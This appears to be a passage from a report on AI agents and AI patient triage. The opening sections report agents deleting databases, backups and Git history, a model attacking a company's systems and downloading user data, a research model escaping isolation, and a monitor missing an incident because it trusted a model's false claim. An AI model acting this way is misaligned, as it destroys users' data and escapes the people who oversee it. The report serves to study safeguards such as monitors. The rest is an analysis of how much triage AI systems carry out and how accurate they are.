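Backups that the agent cannot reach limit the damage when other safeguards fail. At PocketOS the agent deleted the backups along with the database, and Claude Code's script destroyed the Git history because the history was on the same computer as the files. A backup also has to be recent and complete, as the partial recovery in July showed. Vanlightly, a software engineer, asks how people will repair the damage that agents cause, and compares the Replit case with one a few days later, when Google's Gemini CLI deleted a user's files. The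 company that Opus 4.7 attacked could restore its deleted records from a backup, but a backup could not make the downloaded user data private again.

Developers can also require confirmation before an agent does something irreversible. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI suggests prompting GPT-6.2 to keep working on reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them, but to stop when something blocks it and to check with the user before a destructive step. Asking only before such steps should reduce approval fatigue.

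An agent that mistakes a live database for a test one may not recognize that clearing it is destructive, so it may never ask for confirmation. Confirmation is more reliable if the database itself blocks deletions until a person approves them, because the check then doesn't depend on the agent knowing which database it is using.

Automated monitors can stop some of the remaining errors. Anthropic tested several on its three main incidents. Its new monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught the behavior, and the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. Another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's mistaken claim that the systems were simulated.

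Monitors also have to act quickly. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model in training got around its isolation and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so an alert read 15 minutes later would only have helped start the repair.

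### Why incident lists give no failure rate

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by the data-security company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of times agents could have caused damage and didn't. The same 188 cases would be a rate of about one in 5,300 if they came from a million sessions, but about one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion.

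The number of cases is unreliable. A company that loses data has reasons to keep quiet, and someone who loses an afternoon's work may never mention it. Some failures are found only months later, as when Anthropic discovered in August 2026 the incident that involved the early version of Opus 4.6 in January. Some lists also include events in which nothing has gone wrong. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, and its entry *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) covers a model launch with no reported harm.

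Anthropic is unusual in disclosing how many records it searched for incidents. Its first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 evaluation runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500 (one incident spanned four runs). But these runs were cybersecurity exercises without the usual safeguards, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary coding. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity, but most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the models in them had little opportunity to break into outside systems.

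Comparisons between models also don't show how often a model damages customers' systems. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, while the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely to carry out one kind of unauthorized attack in simulations. Both findings can be true because the second covers only one kind of attack.

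A useful rate would compare the number of harmful mistakes with the number of chances an agent had to make one. Anthropic's study of tool calls approximates the second number by counting actions that appeared irreversible, but it did not measure how many were mistakes.

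## How much patient triage do AI systems carry out?

Triage has no public record comparable to pull requests, where coding agents leave marks that anyone can count. The evidence therefore comes from individual deployments, and much of it from the organizations that run or sell the systems. Smart Triage, Rapid Health's system for English general practices, has the highest reported shares of triage work. It rates the urgency of a request and books the appointment. Most other documented systems collect information, route calls or advise a clinician who makes the decision.

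| Deployment | What the system does | Share completed without staff | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Triage at The Groves, England | Rates urgency and books the appointment | 91% of appointments | Unity Insights, an outside evaluator |
| Smart Triage at Sutton Coldfield, England | Rates urgency and books the appointment | 82% of appointments made through the system | The practice and the company |
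| My NHS GP, England | Recommends a service | None during the trial, because clinicians review all its advice | NHS England, for phone queues only |
| Sage at Duke Cancer Institute, US | Takes details and routes calls | No figure, but calls going straight to nurses fell from 75% to 26% | Secondhand reports of Duke's pilot |
| Care Connect at Mass General Brigham, US | Collects symptoms, summarizes them and routes the patient | No figure | – |
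| Healthdirect's helpline, Australia | Supports nurses during calls | No figure | Researchers, for callers' confidence only |

### The 91% at The Groves

Smart Triage allocated 91% of appointments without staff or clinical intervention at the Groves Medical Centre, a general practice with about 17,600 patients in New Malden, southwest London. The practice introduced the system in October 2023, and the figure comes from Unity Insights' evaluation of the results up to February 2024. Health Innovation Kent Surrey Sussex, one of England's health innovation networks, paid for the evaluation (Griffiths, 2024, *AI-powered triage boosts patient access*).

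"Without staff" needs qualifying, because staff still used the system for patients who phoned. England's care regulator, the Care Quality Commission, inspected the practice in October and November 2023, just as it was introducing an online triage and booking system. The Commission's *Inspection Evidence Table* reports that when a patient phoned instead of going online, a member of staff asked the system's questions, filled in the answers and booked one of the appointments it offered. Calls took longer as a result.

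The 91% probably includes such calls. Patients made 18% of requests by phone after the change, so if appointments followed the same pattern, at least nine of the 91 percentage points came from calls in which a person did the typing and booking. The figure is better understood as the share of appointments for which no member of staff judged the urgency, which is larger than the share of the work that the system carried out.

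It is also unclear how many of the practice's appointments the 91% covers. Practice leaders told the inspectors that patients had booked 23% of appointments online in November, but the evaluation implies that about four in five requests came in online. Online use may have risen quickly over the winter, or many appointments, such as follow-ups that doctors book themselves, may not start as requests. In the second case, the 91% would apply to only part of the practice's work.

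Smart Triage's share, the highest in the table, may also be weak evidence of how much triage AI carries out, because the program relies mainly on fixed clinical rules. *Evaluation of AI-Enhanced Triage in Primary Care* (Suwar, 2024) describes it as having no machine learning.

This may explain an apparent contradiction with Shaw and colleagues, who report that final decisions in NHS AI triage remain subject to human review. They describe AI triage as a combination of machine learning and clinical rules, which would exclude a purely rule-based product.

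### Shorter waits at one practice

The average wait for an appointment booked in advance fell from 11 days to three. Building Better Healthcare's *NHS study reveals 73% reduction in GP practice waiting times* (2024) lists other improvements, including 47% fewer phone calls at peak hours, 14% fewer missed appointments and 8% more appointments per working day.

The evaluation compared The Groves before and after the change. This kind of comparison can show that waits fell, but it can't easily show why, because other changes in the same months could have contributed. The Care Quality Commission records that the practice's plan for improving access included the triage system, 15-minute appointments with general practitioners (GPs), and more care from physician associates, nurses and pharmacists. The practice also had two more people handling demand at the busiest time of day. Its group manager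 says it achieved the results without additional staff, so these two may have moved from other duties.

The number of appointments is the clearest sign that software wasn't the only cause. GP appointments grew from 10 minutes to 15, yet the practice delivered 8% more appointments a day. GPs would have needed 62% more time to give them all. No longer sorting requests saves doctors some time, but hardly that much, so other clinicians probably took on many of the appointments. Smart Triage may have helped by sending suitable patients to those clinicians, but it could do so only because the practice had expanded their roles.

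The Groves also started from a low point. In a national survey in early 2023, 29% of its patients found it easy to get through by phone, compared with 50% across England. Organizations often make big changes after an unusually bad period, and some of the improvement that follows would have happened anyway. That is less of a concern at The Groves, because patients had been unhappy with its phones for years.

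A comparison group would help to separate these causes. Suppose ten similar practices without Smart Triage had cut their waits by three days, from 11 to eight, over the same winter. Only five of the eight days gained at The Groves would then be due to the practice's own changes, and those five would still combine the effects of the software, the longer appointments and the new staff roles.

The evidence is stronger for the change's effect on phone use. Patients made 88% of requests by phone before the change and 18% afterward. Unlike longer appointments, a new way to book online can explain that drop.

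The fall in waits also looks smaller when same-day patients are included. The share of triaged patients who got a same-day appointment fell from 62% before the change to 19% afterward, compared with a national average of 44%. If same-day patients had no wait and everyone else had the average wait, the overall wait fell from 4.2 days to 2.4, a reduction of about 42% rather than 73%.

This is good only if those 43 didn't need a same-day appointment. iatroX's *Rapid Health Smart Triage Review (2026)*, from a company that sells another product to general practices, says the fall proves that the system correctly rated most requests as not urgent. The fall could be harmless. Under the old system, some patients probably took a same-day appointment because it was the only kind they could get. Given a choice of slots, patients typically pick one three to seven days ahead, according to the NHS Innovation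 Accelerator's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App*. But a system that rated urgent requests too low would produce the same fall, and only a check of the individual ratings could show whether that happened.

### What the evaluation says about safety and satisfaction

Rapid Health's chief executive, Carmelo Insalaco, said the evaluation was the first to prove that an autonomous clinical system could do the whole process safely. The published findings mostly measure access and workload, which don't establish safety. Simbo AI's *The Impact of Smart Triage on Patient Access*, a blog post from a company that sells phone automation, reports that no major medical mistakes occurred. It also reports that the system sent 0.12% of requests to an emergency department, which is reassuring only if few patients needed emergency care.

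A practice can also have no reported mistakes because it records them poorly. The Care Quality Commission had just found that The Groves had no consistent system for learning from things that went wrong. The practice had logged 11 safety events in a year, five of them with no lesson or action, and some staff could not describe any of these events.

The regulator rated the practice inadequate overall. Most of its reasons, such as poor infection control and weak supervision of staff who prescribe, were unrelated to triage software. But it also found that the practice's leaders had not properly managed the risks of introducing the triage system.

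One of those risks was that the triage system did not use the notes on patients' records, which a receptionist booking by phone would see. A note might say that a patient needed an interpreter or should see the same doctor again. The practice had considered patients who couldn't use the internet, but not those who could book online and still needed such an adjustment. After the system went live, the practice added a line to the booking confirmation asking patients who needed an interpreter to call.

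Patients' overall satisfaction fell from 93% to 89%. Accounts of the evaluation disagree about whether patients found the system easier to use. Suwar reports that 73% found it easier than the old way of booking and 65% found it less stressful. Simbo AI gives the same two percentages for patients who found it harder and more stressful. Suwar is more likely to be right, because in the practice's own survey in November, 62% of 208 patients who had booked online found it easy and 20% did not.

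### Sutton Coldfield and the NHS App

The other published share comes from Sutton Coldfield Group Practice, which has 54,000 patients. Health Tech World's *Practice provides a step-change improvement to patient access with Rapid Health* (2024) reports that Smart Triage processed more than 20,000 requests there in about five months. Of the appointments made through the system, 82% were booked immediately after the patient finished the online questions. Phone queues fell from up to an hour to a few minutes. The practice and Rapid Health produced these figures themselves, without an outside evaluator.

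The 82% excludes requests that did not end in an appointment. If, hypothetically, 600 of 1,000 requests in a week led to appointments through the system, it would book 492 of them immediately, which is 82% of the appointments but only 49% of the requests. The 82% would be the same whether the other 400 patients received advice from the system, spoke to a receptionist or gave up.

Smart Triage has since spread beyond these two practices to more than 200 practices and groups of practices, covering about three million patients, according to Digital Health's *AI tool allows a million patients to book appointments via NHS App*. In April 2026, Rapid Health connected Smart Triage to the national NHS App. Patients could already request an appointment there, but the request usually went to the practice's inbox, where a receptionist or doctor was supposed to triage it within 24 hours. With the link,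 the system rates the request at once and the patient can book in the app.

According to the announcement, more than a million patients can use the link, but that figure doesn't show how many have used it or how often staff stepped in. Practices can also choose what happens after each of the system's ratings, so the share of triage completed without staff could differ widely between practices. Applying The Groves' 91% to three million people would therefore not give a reliable national figure.

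The NHS Innovation Accelerator's announcement lists a 26% rise in clinician satisfaction and 33% more positive patient feedback alongside the results from The Groves. Digital Health quotes the chief medical officer of GP at Hand, a digital-first practice in London, attributing both figures to that practice. Readers could easily conclude that the independent evaluation found these improvements, but patient satisfaction at The Groves fell slightly.

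iatroX mentions a controlled study across 40 practices, registered with England's Health Research Authority, that could provide the comparison The Groves lacks. Shaw and colleagues expect to finish evaluating AI triage in the NHS by the end of January 2027. They plan to interview patients and staff, observe how practices use these systems and propose ways to monitor them, so they should learn more about how triage happens than about how much of it software completes.

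### Answering calls at Duke Cancer Institute

Duke Cancer Institute, in North Carolina, has tested Sage, a voice agent from Ellipsis Health, on the phone line to its triage nurses. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the pilot cut the share of calls going directly to those nurses by nearly two-thirds, and that Duke will extend the agent to all eight of its locations. *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the share fell from 75% to 26%. Both accounts are secondhand, and Yesil does not give the number of calls or the length of the pilot.

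Sage takes callers' details and filters out requests that are not clinical, but it did not triage the other half of the calls. Suppose that 60 of every 100 callers have symptoms and 40 want to change an appointment or ask about paperwork. Before the pilot, 75 callers go straight to a nurse: all 60 with symptoms and 15 of the others. Afterward, Sage sends all 40 administrative calls to the schedulers, puts 26 callers with symptoms straight through to a nurse, and takes details from the other 34 before a nurse calls them back. The share of calls going straight to a nurse falls from 75% to 26%, but nurses still assess the symptoms of the same 60 people.

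In this example, Sage saves nurses time on paperwork and note-taking but does none of their triage. The real mix of calls at Duke may differ, and it can't be worked out from the two percentages.

Routing involves some clinical judgment, though, because the agent has to recognize which calls are clinical. A patient on chemotherapy might call to move an appointment and mention feeling shivery. Yesil points out that even a low fever can be a sign of a life-threatening infection in such patients. If the agent sends the call to a scheduler, it has in effect rated the patient as not urgent, even though it wasn't asked to assess urgency. Duke could look for such errors by having nurses listen to a sample of the calls that never reached them.

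Assessing symptoms is a separate function even in Ellipsis Health's products. In April 2026, the company announced a partnership with Clearstep, whose triage tools would let Sage assess symptoms during a call. The announcement doesn't show that Duke uses this function.

Yesil also reports a projection that Duke's agent will save 7,200 hours of triage staff time a year, or about three and a half full-time jobs across eight locations.

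### Systems that prepare the decision

Several other systems do more than route calls but leave the decision to a clinician. Care Connect, at the Boston-area hospital group Mass General Brigham, asks patients about their symptoms, writes a summary for a clinician and follows preset pathways to direct patients to a virtual or in-person visit. According to ReachMD's *AI in Primary Care* (2026), clinicians review cases remotely and take on some of the schedulers' work. ReachMD gives no figures for waiting times or the share of patients the system routes correctly, and recommends that the program track such outcomes.

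NHS England is developing a triage tool for the NHS App, separate from Smart Triage. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* calls it My NHS GP. The tool adapts its questions to a patient's answers, then either recommends a service, such as a pharmacy, or gives clinicians the information they need to set priorities. The plan is to reach more than 200,000 patients within a year and all users of the app by April 2028. UKNIP's *Health Secretary Defends NHS AI Triage Rollout to 200000 Patients* reports that clinicians review all of the tool's advice during the trial and can override it.

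The evidence for expanding My NHS GP is thin. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* cites a trial at one practice in Sussex, where 29% fewer people queued on the phone. Any online form that patients are willing to use would probably shorten the queue, even if it forwarded every request to a doctor. The result doesn't show whether the tool's recommendations were good or how often clinicians changed them. The rate of changes would be easy to record while clinicians are reviewing everything, and it would be more useful than the queue figure for deciding when they can stop.

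Another project, in Surrey and Sussex, addresses the weakness that inspectors found at The Groves. The University of Oxford describes a system that summarizes a patient's request and uses the patient's record to score how complex their health needs are. A clinician then makes the triage decision in less than three minutes. The researchers plan to study whether this shortens waits and helps patients keep seeing the same doctor.

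Australia's national helpline is the best-documented example outside Britain and the United States. Healthdirect Australia's *Research shows Healthdirect is transforming how Australians access healthcare* describes the service as AI-assisted virtual triage and uses more than 1.5 million records from April 2023 to March 2025. The share of callers who were unsure what kind of care they needed fell from 43% at the start of the call to 0.2% at the end.

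That result measures callers' confidence, and callers can be confident in bad advice. It also doesn't show what the AI contributed. *When AI picks up* (Orzechowski, 2025) lists Healthdirect and the Portuguese health insurer Médis as customers of Infermedica, which makes decision-support tools for nurses. A worried parent who talks to a nurse for ten minutes would probably feel less unsure even if the nurse had no such tool. Infermedica's newer voice agent collects symptoms before the nurse picks up, which the company says shortens calls by up to four minutes. The nurse still makes the decision, as at Duke.

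### Administrative and clinical work in hospitals

In 2026, executives at large American health systems told Becker's Hospital Review that agents were spreading mainly in administration. At Intermountain Health, which runs 33 hospitals, an agent sorted more than 150,000 reports of computer problems in five months and saved an estimated 20,000 staff hours, or eight minutes per report. Intermountain calls this "triaging", so a count of hospitals that use AI for triage could include one that uses it only to sort computer problems. Intermountain's agents also cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments.

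At Catholic Health, on Long Island, a voice agent helps patients who have forgotten their username or password for the online patient portal. *Eliminating patient hold times*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the agent handles 64% of calls without passing them to a person, up from 54% on the first day. With about 5,000 calls a month at $10 each, that would save about $32,000 a month, which is consistent with the $60,000 Catholic Health says it saved in the first two months. The 64% could include callers who hung up without getting help.

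The same executives were much more cautious about clinical work. Eric Shelley of Northwestern Medicine said hospitals were "still in the first inning" where patient safety was at stake. Jane Moran of Mass General Brigham said the group had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents, which is consistent with the clinician review in Care Connect. HonorHealth, in Arizona, uses agents to follow up with patients after they leave the hospital and to arrange tests before surgery, but has not yet extended them beyond the departments that handle those tasks.

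The executives attribute the difference to how much error each kind of work can tolerate. A patient who gets the wrong password link can call again. Administrative results are also easier to check. Catholic Health can tell within minutes whether a patient has logged in, whereas a hospital may need weeks to find out that a patient should have come in sooner. Hospitals therefore need longer to trust an agent that rates symptoms than one that resets passwords, even if both work equally well.

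English general practice shows a similar pattern, though Smart Triage is a clear exception. NHS England's *AI in General Practice* (2025) surveyed suppliers about the use of their products in roughly 650 practices in the southeast. Suppliers reported automatic registration of new patients at 358 sites, AI transcription of consultations at 222 and AI triage and routing at 136. The last figure is too low because Rapid Health did not provide data. But 93 of the 136 used Anima, which, according to iatroX, collects patients' information and queues it for staff to triage.

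## How often do AI systems misjudge how urgent a case is?

A system that completes a large share of triage may still get many of its ratings wrong. Researchers have tested AI systems mainly on written cases and past hospital records, and accuracy has ranged from nearly perfect to not far above chance. The systems rarely miss a textbook emergency such as a stroke. They do worse when the danger is less obvious, and they often send people with minor complaints to a doctor or a hospital. Few studies involve patients who are waiting for care, and there is hardly any evidence on systems that rate such patients without supervision.

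### Missed emergencies and false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies that a system rates as emergencies. Specificity is the share of all other cases that it rates as less urgent. Suppose a health service receives 10,000 requests, 100 of which are emergencies, and uses a system with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The system catches 95 of the emergencies and misses five. It also wrongly rates 10% of the other 9,900 requests, or 990, as emergencies.

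Only about one alarm in 11 is real. A nurse who checks every alarm may start to dismiss them out of habit, much as developers come to approve an agent's requests. Nurses who check only the alarms also won't find the five missed emergencies, which are among the 8,915 requests that the system rated as less urgent. If the system were made more cautious, so that sensitivity rose to 99% and specificity fell to 80%, it would miss one emergency instead of five but raise 1,980 false alarms instead of 990.

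Many tests contain a far higher share of emergencies than a general health service sees, which can make a system look more useful than it would be in practice. The table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to 10,000 cases with two different shares of emergencies.

| | Half are emergencies | 1% are emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies | 250 | 5 |
| False alarms | 500 | 990 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 90% | 9% |
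| Correct ratings | 92.5% | 90% |
| Correct ratings if the answer is always "emergency" | 50% | 1% |
| Correct ratings if the answer is never "emergency" | 50% | 99% |

Overall accuracy means little unless one also knows what share of cases are emergencies. If half are, a system that always answers "emergency" is right half the time and misses nobody. If only 100 of 10,000 patients have emergencies, the same system would send 9,900 people to hospital unnecessarily. A system that never answers "emergency" would be right for 99% of those 10,000 patients but would miss all 100 who are in danger.

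### Written cases

A vignette is a short written description of a patient for which clinicians have agreed on the right answer. Vignettes are inexpensive to produce and can include rare emergencies, but the person writing one has already done part of the triage by choosing which facts to mention.

In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 vignettes, half of them emergencies, so a rule that labeled every case an emergency would be right half the time. In August 2026 they gave each vignette three times to six chatbots, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4. The chatbots chose the right level of care 89% of the time. They recognized between 93% and 100% of the emergencies and labeled at most 4% of the other cases as emergencies. They were less accurate with patients who could safely stay at home, getting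 between 52% and 88% of those cases right.

The urologists who graded the answers found a dangerous error in 3.1% of them, such as advice that could delay care or lead to unsafe self-treatment. The chatbots also gave inconsistent ratings across the three attempts for 4% to 22% of the vignettes, depending on the chatbot. Claude Opus 4.8 recommended less than emergency care at least once for three of the 25 emergencies.

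OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for consumers in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 vignettes, each in 16 versions. The system under-triaged 51.6% of the clear emergencies and over-triaged 64.8% of the cases that a patient could safely monitor at home.

The 51.6% comes from 33 errors in 64 answers about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood). Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. Ramaswamy's team also tested stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the aorta, and ChatGPT Health recognized the emergency in all 128 answers. The under-triage rate across all six conditions was 17%. The rate depends heavily on which emergencies researchers choose to test.

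Other results from the same test suggest that details with little bearing on urgency can change how ChatGPT Health responds. In borderline cases, adding a statement that played down the symptoms raised the share of recommendations that shifted from 3% to 13%. In a vignette about a patient with suicidal thoughts who had identified a method, the system displayed its crisis message in all 16 versions without test results, but in none of the 16 that included laboratory values and vital signs.

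In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the 51.6% comes from how Ramaswamy's team asked the questions. The original prompt required a single letter from A to D and told the chatbot to choose one even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro's team gave the same vignettes to six general-purpose models, though not to ChatGPT Health itself. On the four emergency vignettes, under-triage was 17% with the original prompt, 50% when the models answered a patient-style message in their own words, and 21% when they answered that message with one letter.

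All the supposed under-triage in the free-text answers was advice to see a doctor soon, usually the same day. Many answers also told the patient to go to the emergency department under certain conditions, such as a high ketone test result. Graders had to give each answer a single letter, and they chose the one for "within 24–48 hours". A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers also disagreed that the asthma vignette was a clear emergency. The 51.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails its users. But conditional advice protects only patients who can follow it, and these tests didn't measure whether patients would.

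The defense also depends on chatbots asking for missing information when they need it. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested this by revealing each case in stages. A person who writes only "I feel dizzy" could be having a stroke or could have skipped lunch, so the chatbot should ask for more information. When prompted to be brief, safe and action-oriented, 11 models responded mainly by asking for information in only 33.5% of such cases. Some of the other responses may also have included a question, but a dizzy person could easily miss it after several paragraphs of advice.

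An AI system could refer uncertain cases to a nurse if its confidence ratings were reliable. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots rated their own confidence on 112 psychiatric vignettes. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of their ratings, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency, so escalating only low-confidence cases would have caught none of those 23.

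### Simulated conversations

In ordinary triage, a patient mentions one complaint and the system has to ask for the rest. *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that does this using 100 flowcharts from an American Medical Association handbook, built by a team led from the University of California San Diego. One of its three parts picks the flowchart that best fits the patient's age, sex and main complaint, another works out whether each reply means yes, no or neither, and the third phrases the next question.

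The chatbot picked the right flowchart for 84.66% of simulated opening statements. It then handled 99.10% of 37,200 simulated replies correctly. Pausing to confirm an unclear answer could count as correct handling.

The chatbot's 99% accuracy in following a flowchart does not make up for its 84% accuracy in finding the right one. Suppose a man having a heart attack writes that he feels sick and has a pain high in his stomach, and the chatbot opens the flowchart for stomach pain. It asks about his bowels and his last meal, interprets every reply correctly and recommends a routine appointment. If that flowchart contains no question about his chest or arm, he gets the wrong advice without any visible mistake. The system had no way to detect that it had chosen the wrong flowchart or to recover. Liu and colleagues found that related symptoms such as chest pain and shortness of breath were a common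 cause of confusion, which is worrying because both can signal an emergency.

Small navigation errors add up. If a flowchart has eight questions and the chatbot handles each correctly 99.1% of the time, it gets all eight right about 93% of the time. Multiplying that by the 84.66% gives a fully correct path in roughly 79% of conversations, if the errors are independent. Some wrong paths would still end in the right advice.

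*AI chatbot helps guide patients on when to seek care*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes the test as more than 30,000 simulated patient interactions. But each reply was a separate test of one question, and language models wrote the replies, so the test did not show how the chatbot would handle a whole conversation. The right flowchart was among the top three 95% of the time, so showing patients all three would help, but they would then have to choose between them.

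*SIM-UT* (2026) is closer to real use than these studies. It uses simulated users to test three health chatbots already in service on WhatsApp, for respiratory screening in India, hearing care in South Africa, and diabetes coaching in Kenya. It recommends testing every triage chatbot in service this way because most existing tests use clear, single messages in English.

In a randomized study, researchers asked members of the public to play the patient in short descriptions of common medical situations, and assigned them to use either one of three chatbots or their usual sources. Chatbot users were less likely to identify the condition and no better at choosing where to seek care, according to the researchers' own account in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*. A chatbot that does well on complete vignettes may therefore still fail to help someone who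 leaves out an important symptom or misreads the advice.

### Past hospital records

Records of past patients contain gaps, abbreviations and ordinary complaints that vignettes leave out. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on both kinds of case. With a simple prompt, it gave the correct urgency level for 79% of the teaching cases in a triage handbook. On records from a US emergency department, it agreed with the triage nurse in 57% of cases.

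The largest of these studies, *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026), uses 39,375 cases from a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. It compares seven models with the physicians who triaged the patients on arrival. The models and physicians both used the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent).

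| Model | Same level as the physician | Weighted kappa | Average over-triage, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 59.4% | 0.467 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 43.6% | 0.465 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.0% | 0.402 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 3 | 36.7% | 0.304 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.0 | 34.2% | 0.261 | 0.74 |
| ChatGPT-5 Thinking | 39.5% | 0.258 | 0.26 |
| ChatGPT-5 Instant | 40.1% | 0.176 | 0.15 |

The paper's abstract reports a best agreement of 61.7% and a kappa of about 0.467 for both DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 4. The table above uses the detailed results, in which DeepSeek's agreement is slightly lower than in the abstract and Claude's is much lower.

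Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Two raters who both put most patients in level 3 will often agree even if neither looks at the patient. Kappa corrects for this by comparing the disagreement between the raters with the disagreement one would expect if each had handed out the same number of each rating at random:

*κ* = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

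A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Nedos and colleagues used a version that weights each disagreement by the square of the number of levels between the two ratings, so confusing level 2 with level 3 counts as 1, but confusing level 2 with level 5 counts as 9. DeepSeek's kappa of 0.467 means its weighted disagreement with the physicians was 53% of the amount expected by chance. Gemini 2.5 had nearly the same kappa with far fewer exact matches, probably because more of its disagreements were small.

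All seven models rated cases as more urgent than they were on average, but some also made serious errors in the other direction. When Nedos and colleagues asked which patients needed a hospital bed, ChatGPT-5 Instant identified fewer than a quarter of those the physicians had admitted. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most balanced on that question, with sensitivity and specificity of about 75%, but it often missed patients who belonged in the shock room, where staff treat the most critical cases.

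The comparison put the models at a disadvantage in some ways. The physicians could see whether a patient was pale or struggling to breathe, while the models had only the notes, which sometimes lacked vital signs. The models are also more than a year old, and Nedos and colleagues gave all of them the same basic prompt with no examples of how the hospital rates its patients.

Showing a model similar past cases can make its triage much more accurate. In Lee and colleagues' test on US records, giving GPT-4o 40 such cases raised its accuracy from 57% to 68% and cut under-triage from 32% to 14%, though over-triage rose from 11% to 18%. A Hong Kong study, *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026), gave DeepSeek-V3 the local triage guidelines as well as similar past cases. The model's agreement with senior nurses on 236 patients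 rose from 54% to 80%, with a weighted kappa of 0.90, compared with 0.89 between two senior nurses rating the same patients. The Greek results may therefore partly reflect models lacking information about the hospital's triage practices, rather than being unable to recognize a sick patient.

### Agreement with clinicians and what happens to patients

Studies that use a clinician's rating as the right answer can't show when the clinician was wrong. Suppose a woman comes in with vague nausea, and the physician rates her as level 4, or low urgency, although she is having a heart attack. A model that also rates her as level 4 is scored as correct, while a model that rates her as level 2 is scored as over-triaging, even though level 2 is correct.

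Wong and Wong therefore also looked at what happened to 226 of the patients afterward. Of the 130 whose illness turned out to be serious, the nurses on duty had recognized 117 (90.0%), while the system with guidelines and past cases recognized 124 (95.4%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it rests on few patients at one hospital. The system's specificity, the share of non-serious cases it correctly identified, was about the same as the nurses'.

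The Hong Kong result is evidence that trained people also make serious triage errors, but it does not show that the system could replace them. The system worked from notes the nurses had written, so it depended on them to ask the right questions and measure the right things. It also took about a minute per case, with no queue of patients waiting. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji regards real-world triage as the decisive test and thinks human clinicians are still better at it. The Hong Kong result weakens that view but does not refute it, because nobody acted on the system's ratings.

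Outcomes are also an imperfect standard. If a nurse rates a patient as urgent and prompt treatment prevents a complication, the patient may go home the same day and look in the records like someone who could have waited. To measure the effect of triage, researchers have to compare similar patients whose care followed different triage systems.

### Bias between groups of patients

To test for bias, Lee and colleagues took the records of 205 emergency patients and changed only the sex and race, so any difference in results between two versions of the same patient had to come from those changes. After removing records with too little information, they had 2,280 versions, which they tested on seven models from 2024 and early 2025.

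GPT-4o mini showed the widest gap between demographic groups. On a scale where lower numbers mean faster care, it rated the patients at 2.38 on average when the record described a Native Hawaiian woman and 3.05 when it described a white man. Several other models also showed significant differences by race or sex, but OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did not. Prompting models to reason step by step reduced the gaps in most cases.

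The direction of the bias appears to vary from model to model. Lee and colleagues describe white men as the least prioritized group across all seven models, but their own figures show this for only three, including one tie. A hospital would therefore have to test the exact model it uses, and test again after an update.

Ramaswamy's team found no significant effect of race or gender on ChatGPT Health's ratings. In the cases they compared, ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients 17.0% of the time and white patients 14.3% of the time, a difference of three answers. That difference is too small to establish a bias or to rule out a substantial one.

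Nedos and colleagues cite studies of human triage in which Black and Hispanic patients often received less urgent scores than white patients. A model that learns from past cases could reproduce this disparity, and a model without such examples could introduce a different one.

### Supervised use with patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients and suggests possible diagnoses. It is one of the few studies with people actually seeking care. 100 patients of a Boston clinic talked to AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each conversation live and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk.

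The physicians stopped none of the conversations. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases. Independent physicians judged its care plans about as safe and appropriate as those of the clinic's staff, but less practical and less cost-effective.

These results provide little evidence about triage. The clinic's staff had already decided that none of the patients needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. No patient went to an emergency department from the study, so it did not test AMIE's ability to send someone there, as Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge. Because the study included no emergencies, it also could not measure AMIE's sensitivity in detecting them.

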